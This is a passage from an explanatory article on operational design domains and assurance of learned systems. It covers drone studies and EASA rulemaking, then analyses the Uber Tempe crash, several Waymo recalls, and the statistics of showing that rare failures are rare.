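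EASA's concept paper also does not specify how developers should write down the two domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format for both. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the parameters of the data that a learned component can receive, rather than from scenarios as ODDs for road vehicles do. This suits a network whose inputs are quantities such as speed and altitude. An emergency landing in a busy park would still need scenarios, because people may walk into the landing site after the network has chosen it.

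### Rules for learned components and long-distance flights

EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it to comments for three months, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. The operational domain is one of the main subjects of NPA 2025-07, according to a training manager quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In the same article, the European pilots' association ECA calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach decisions.

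Engineers are also writing an industry standard for learned components in aircraft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European standards body EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The joint committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

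In the United States, operators have traditionally needed an individual waiver to fly a small drone beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) could fly below 400 feet in FAA-approved areas, with restrictions that depended on the population below. As in SORA, these conditions mostly limit exposure to harm.

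The proposal also changed what drone designers could assume about other aircraft. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in much of the airspace they would have priority over those that didn't. Groups representing private pilots objected because some light aircraft have no transmitter. The priority rule makes a drone easier to design, because it needs only a radio receiver to detect the aircraft it must avoid. But the rule shifts risk to pilots without transmitters, who may not see a small drone in time to avoid it.

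### A drone in a mine

An underground mine has no other air traffic, and its operator can control who enters. But satellite signals don't reach it, and its walls are close. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a simulated quadcopter in a mine they had recreated in a laboratory and scanned with lasers. Their model of the domain includes airflow, visibility, moisture, temperature, dust, light, methane, people, machinery and wall materials, which can combine in thousands of ways.

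For testing, they reduced the domain to five yes-or-no factors: whether the route turns a corner, whether it has an obstacle, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. These give 32 situations. A program picks situations at random, flies the drone through each one and records any collision or failure to slow down near a person. If every situation is equally likely at each pick, it takes about 130 flights on average to cover all 32.

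By default, the mine had overhead lighting throughout. In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to follow its route for a short distance and turn a corner, but then it hit a bar. Its first safety requirement was to avoid collisions in all operating conditions, so the developers would have to improve its sensing or exclude darkness from the ODD. Excluding darkness would remove half of the 32 situations and restrict the drone to mines with good lighting, although it might be most useful after an accident that had cut the power.

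Proma and colleagues then checked whether their method could detect faults they had introduced deliberately. They delayed the detection of a person by 3 seconds, sent the drone a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and increased a threshold used in navigation. Each fault caused a violation, and the program detected all three, but three faults are too few to estimate how many the method would miss. The drone's controller adapts during flight, but Proma and colleagues don't describe it as learned, so the study is better evidence about the testing method than about learned control.

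### Emergency landing and drone racing

In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet studied a neural network that looks for a safe landing area in camera images when a drone fails over a populated area but can still steer. A monitor checks the network's output before the drone relies on it. They compared three monitors and found that using the network and monitor together was much safer than opening a parachute as soon as a failure occurs. A parachute is a fairly easy baseline to beat because it drifts with the wind, but it would still be useful as a last resort when the monitor rejects every landing area or the drone can no longer steer.

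The best-known learned drone controller was built for racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel, describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around an indoor track with seven gates. Software estimated the drone's position and motion from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and a small neural network turned those estimates into commands for thrust and rotation. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulation adjusted with data from real flights. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time.

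Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift's performance depended on the track looking as it did during training, and that a change in lighting could make the perception system fail. Human pilots coped better with such changes and could often fly on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. Swift's ODD was therefore roughly one known indoor track with familiar lighting.

Swift lost ten races, eight of them because it hit a gate or the other drone. A full race took it about 17 seconds, so it crashed eight times in about seven minutes of racing. The loss-of-control rate assumed for SAIL II is less than once in 6,000 minutes. Swift's record shows that exceptional skill inside a narrow domain is not evidence of the reliability that flights near people require. However, its crash rate isn't a fair measure of how reliable the method could be, because racing rewards risks that a delivery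 drone would never take.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on another prepared indoor course. It used a single camera and a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors.

Swift learned by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. EASA's concept paper postpones detailed guidance on it to a later edition. EUROCAE plans a report, targeted for June 2027, on what ED-324 would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

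## Where do these models fail in open environments?

On public roads, a model of the operating domain usually fails because it lacks a category or relation that matters, its boundary is too vague to apply, the world has changed since engineers wrote it, or people have changed their behaviour because of the vehicle. A car can also drive badly in a situation that its model describes well, and a richer ontology then helps little. The developer needs a better way to detect when the car leaves the ODD if the failure happens outside it, and a better controller if the failure happens inside.

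### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's report, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not slow down for her.

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from its recent movements and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier movements. The woman's class changed repeatedly:

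| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
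| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the software to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency. If a collision was unavoidable after that, the software was designed not to brake hard. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at its speed before braking. A correct prediction within 3.5 seconds of detection would therefore have left enough room to stop.

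The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, identified the same missing category from early press coverage. Adding the category would not have been enough, because the software could already predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman it hit as one. A person pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into any of Uber's four classes, so a relation such as "pedestrian pushes bicycle" would have described her better.

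The most useful idea from Bjørner's method would have been the unique identifier, which stays with an entity when its other properties change. With one, the system would have kept the woman's recorded movements each time it reclassified her, and those movements would have shown her crossing towards the car's lane. Uber made a similar change after the crash.

Volvo's own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, probably did not need such a category. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking active, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

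The situation was inside Uber's ODD. The car was on a mapped route, the road was dry, and Uber allowed testing at night. Four signs on the central strip prohibited pedestrians from crossing, although a brick pattern there looked like a path. As on the motorway, the prohibition did not keep people away. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

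### "Heavy rain" and water that may be too deep

Uber also excluded "heavy rain" from its tests. Its software would not engage off a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether rain was heavy. PAS 1883 and A.U.T.O. set different thresholds for heavy rain, so two careful operators could disagree about when to stop. This vagueness played no part in the Tempe crash.

A vague boundary mattered for Waymo on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed to recall 3,791 vehicles.

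The term "untraversable" defines the boundary by what happens to a car that crosses it. An ontology could replace the term with the water's depth, the speed of the current and the limits of the particular vehicle. Engineers could then write precise tests, but the car would still have trouble measuring the depth of muddy water. A better rule for handling uncertainty would have helped more, because the car in effect could not determine whether the water was traversable, and on faster roads it slowed down when it should have stopped.

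The notice doesn't specify whether the flooded road was inside the ODD. Waymo responded by excluding more conditions from the "approved scope of operation", which suggests the earlier scope allowed the car on that road.

### Closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six incidents in Phoenix the following April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes both sets of incidents and lists 3,871 vehicles under the recall.

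The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a current map could have marked them. Bjørner's road net can already represent a closed lane as a lane with an empty state. Finding out that the state has changed is harder, and a richer ontology doesn't supply that information.

The recall notice gives two possible causes for the Bay Area failures. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, and some may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better categories might help with recognition, but how the car ranks two hazards depends on its controller.

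A closed lane is presumably outside the ODD, since nobody is supposed to drive in it. If a car misses the closure signs and enters the lane, it has left its ODD without noticing, which is a monitoring error. If it recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, it made a bad decision while it was still inside the ODD.

Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a major blackout put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. This failure also followed a change in road conditions that left the layout the same. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and a surge of requests during the blackout delayed the answers.

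The cars could therefore usually handle one dark signal. The trouble came because they all depended on the same staff for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds. Five people can answer them. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 people.

A richer ontology could have helped here, because it can represent relations such as dependence. Engineers could record which signals share a power supply and which cars share a support team, then examine what happens when that supply or team fails. An ODD that describes the surroundings of a single car leaves this information out.

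### A school bus with active signals

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for a bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between stopping for school buses and avoiding obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car's software could treat it as obstructing the bus it was waiting for, and the car would move off.

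The car drove badly inside its ODD, and the model already included school buses and their signals. An ontology could express the missing exception by treating boarding as a perdurant (an event that unfolds over time) that lasts until the bus switches off its lights and retracts its arm. The aim of not obstructing the bus wouldn't apply during boarding. A simpler safeguard would be a separate rule that keeps the car stationary while the signals are active, whatever the car predicts about the bus.

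On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped and asked a remote assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The question contained the right concepts, but the assistant's answer was wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

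### People who adapt to the vehicle

Uber relied on its operator in Tempe to watch the road and brake in an emergency. For 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB attributes her distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The board also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for reducing the crew from two people to one.

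A fuller list of conditions could help. The Chinese standard already includes the driver's attention, and a camera inside the car can monitor it. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring and brought back the second operator.

Deliberate interference is harder to list. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An engineer could add the relation "cone on the ego vehicle", but the activists could then choose another object. Engineers could not estimate how often this happens from recordings made before the robotaxis arrived, because nobody had a reason to do it then.

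Ordinary pedestrians may adapt too. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* to argue that people will step into the road more freely once they expect every car to stop. If he is right, a developer who estimates pedestrians' behaviour from today's traffic will underestimate how often the car has to brake for them. An ontology can include stepping into the road, but how often people do it in future will depend partly on how the car behaves.

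### What do the lists omit?

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that developers need to consider much more than weather and road types. Their lists include local traffic laws and customs, how recent the map is, and temporary departures from it. They also ask developers to state which rare elements, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, are in scope.

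In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Waymo's engineers surely knew that police direct traffic, so a longer list of operating conditions would not have helped much by itself. They also needed a rule for how long an instruction remains valid once the car can no longer see the person who gave it.

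Harper and colleagues have developed a more systematic search called *environmental survey hazard analysis*. The analyst uses guide-words to classify features of the surroundings, works out how the machine might interact with each feature, and records any interaction that could cause harm. The search includes "non-mission" interactions, which have nothing to do with the machine's job. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives the example of a robot waiter. Its job involves customers, tables and drinks, but a café may also contain children, guide dogs and holes in the floor.

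Some of the original guide-words describe an object's shape as a sensor would see it, such as "point-like" or "line-like". An analyst who considered line-like objects might well think of the fallen power cable. But Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that nobody has proved the guide-words complete. They want to base the guide-words on a formal ontology, so that developers can at least show they considered every *category* of feature. This would support a legal argument that the developers had reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is a weaker claim than a measured probability of harm.

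The number of combinations limits this approach, as it limits testing. Each feature that can be present or absent doubles the number of situations to analyse, so adding missing features to the list makes it harder to use. McCarthy warned of the same problem with lists of preconditions.

Harper and Caleb-Solly hope to limit this growth by making categories disjoint, so that nothing belongs to two at once. Ten labels that can overlap allow 1,024 combinations, while 10 disjoint categories allow only 10 possibilities. The disadvantage is that a program with disjoint categories has to choose one even when an object has features of two, as the woman with the bicycle did.

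There is still little evidence for the method. Its developers have applied it to small problems in robotics and tried it in workshops, mostly with researchers and students. They reviewed several upper ontologies, including BFO, and found none with all the properties they needed.

### The heavy tail

Whether engineers can repair a model by adding the hazards it lacks depends on how those hazards are distributed. The table compares two invented cases. In both, a car averages 100,000 miles between hazards it can't handle.

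| | A few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Kinds that appear at least once in 170 million miles | All 10 | About 1,560 |
| Hazards that remain after engineers fix those kinds | None | One per 118,000 miles |

The right-hand column has a *heavy tail*, meaning rare kinds together account for much of the danger. Even after 170 million miles and 1,560 successful repairs, the car is only slightly safer.

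Showing by testing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a car fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p.

Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and none of its recorded incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only pedestrian collision rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

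Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars have a lower rate, and 3 billion to show that they have less than a tenth of the human rate.

Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). They had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, both after another road user ran into the Waymo. With two crashes, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so that distance shows only that the fatal crash rate is below 3.7 per 100 million miles. With no fatal crashes, the upper limit would have been 1.8. Waymo could reasonably exclude crashes that others caused, but it would then have to exclude them from the rate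 for human drivers too.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that p stays constant. The blackout violated the first assumption because one event affected many cars at once. Software updates violate the second. The school-bus fault appeared with an August 2025 release, so miles driven before it could not have revealed the fault.

Simulation provides more miles, but Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that if an event never occurs in a simulator, developers can't tell whether it is rare in the world or the simulator can't produce it.

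Less severe crashes are more frequent, so the evidence about them is stronger. According to The American Bazaar, Waymo claimed 13 times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. By September it was claiming a 95% reduction, or 20 times fewer, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 39 serious crashes over a given distance and Waymo had three. Waymo would clearly be safer, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to about 60.

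Waymo reported these figures, which are averages over all its driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts them with the company's suspension of freeway rides in November. The figures and the suspension are compatible because Waymo reported no collisions in closed freeway lanes, and crash rates don't include near misses.

### Can developers repair the model from fleet data?

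The usual reply to an incomplete model is that developers can update it. When one robotaxi meets something new, its developer can correct the software in every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. Waymo's recalls provide a test of this argument, with the position as of 20 November 2026:

| Problem | Response | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November 2026 |
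| Flooded roads | Narrower scope of operation from 20 April 2026 | Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May |
| Freeway construction | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 | New incidents, a California ban and a second recall |
| Police directing traffic | Software update, completed on 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

Waymo's record with school buses is poor. Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. They may have several causes, given the remote assistant's wrong answer. If the cars were meeting more buses, the number of incidents could also have risen even as the rate fell.

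In January, Waymo's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Buses in Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Waymo had at least 24 there in about half a school year, or roughly 48 in a full one. To match the human rate, its cars would have to account for about one in 200 of all encounters with stopped buses. His statement doesn't include that share, so the counts can't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer.

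Waymo could quickly measure how often its cars wrongly pass stopped buses. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week, and at 3,000 a week it would reach that number in ten weeks.

Waymo's update for freeway construction zones also did not solve the problem. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, after updating its cars to recognise these zones better and slow down in them. On 5 November a car drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Waymo also halted freeway rides in its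 other markets and was still working on a fix on 20 November.

School buses and roadworks are common, so the heavy tail of rare events does not explain these failures. Both were known hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448 by the time of the updates. The developers had learned from fleet data what to fix, but their fixes were not sufficient. A fleet would need to drive 3 billion miles for a 95% chance of encountering a once-in-a-billion-miles hazard at least once.

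### Would a narrower domain be enough?

A developer can also exclude a difficult condition until its cars can handle it. This works well when the condition is tied to a place or time the operator knows in advance. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, and Waymo can keep testing there with trained specialists at the wheel.

Floods and school buses are harder to exclude by restricting where and when cars drive. Waymo's interim remedy for flooding uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places where fast roads are likely to flood. This should reduce encounters with floods, but a burst water main could still flood a road on a dry day. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when its school buses were running, and Waymo refused. That restriction would have prevented most encounters with the buses, but it would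 also have halted service at busy times of day.

Narrowing the domain can also move risk elsewhere. If Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a passenger who switches to a human-driven taxi may be in more danger. But public freeway rides began only in November 2025, and most of Waymo's 170 million miles probably came from ordinary streets, so we can't tell from the published average whether stopping freeway rides makes people safer.

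### Can a system generalise beyond the list?

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that the list itself is the problem. A system that learns from a very large and varied set of recordings may respond well to an object that nobody has named. Uber's crash partly supports this argument, because the software failed by forcing the woman into classes and ignoring her movements when the class changed. A system without those classes might have learned to brake for anything moving into its path.

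This kind of generalisation is more plausible for physical obstacles than for conventions. A fallen cable and a fallen branch both block the road, so experience with one may help with the other. But learning to avoid collisions doesn't teach a car to wait for a stationary school bus when the next lane is clear, or not to overtake officers who are holding back traffic. A system also trained on text might have learned these rules, though it would still have to recognise when they apply.

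The safety data do not establish how safely these models drive without supervision in open environments. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known system built largely on end-to-end learning, and Tesla publishes crash rates well below the national average. However, these self-reported figures mostly cover driving with a human supervisor who can take over when the system is about to fail, so they measure the driver and the system together. Waymo's figures cover driving without a supervisor in the car, but only within a restricted domain, so they can't show how well the system would drive outside it.

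A developer could test the claim more directly by removing every recording of one kind of hazard from the training data, retraining the system and measuring how it responds to that hazard. To show with 95% confidence that the system handles more than 99% of unfamiliar kinds, the developer would need to test about 300 kinds, chosen at random from those the car might meet, without a failure. Ten thousand recordings of fallen cables would count as one kind. Nobody has a complete list of kinds to choose from, so even this test would favour hazards that engineers had already thought of.
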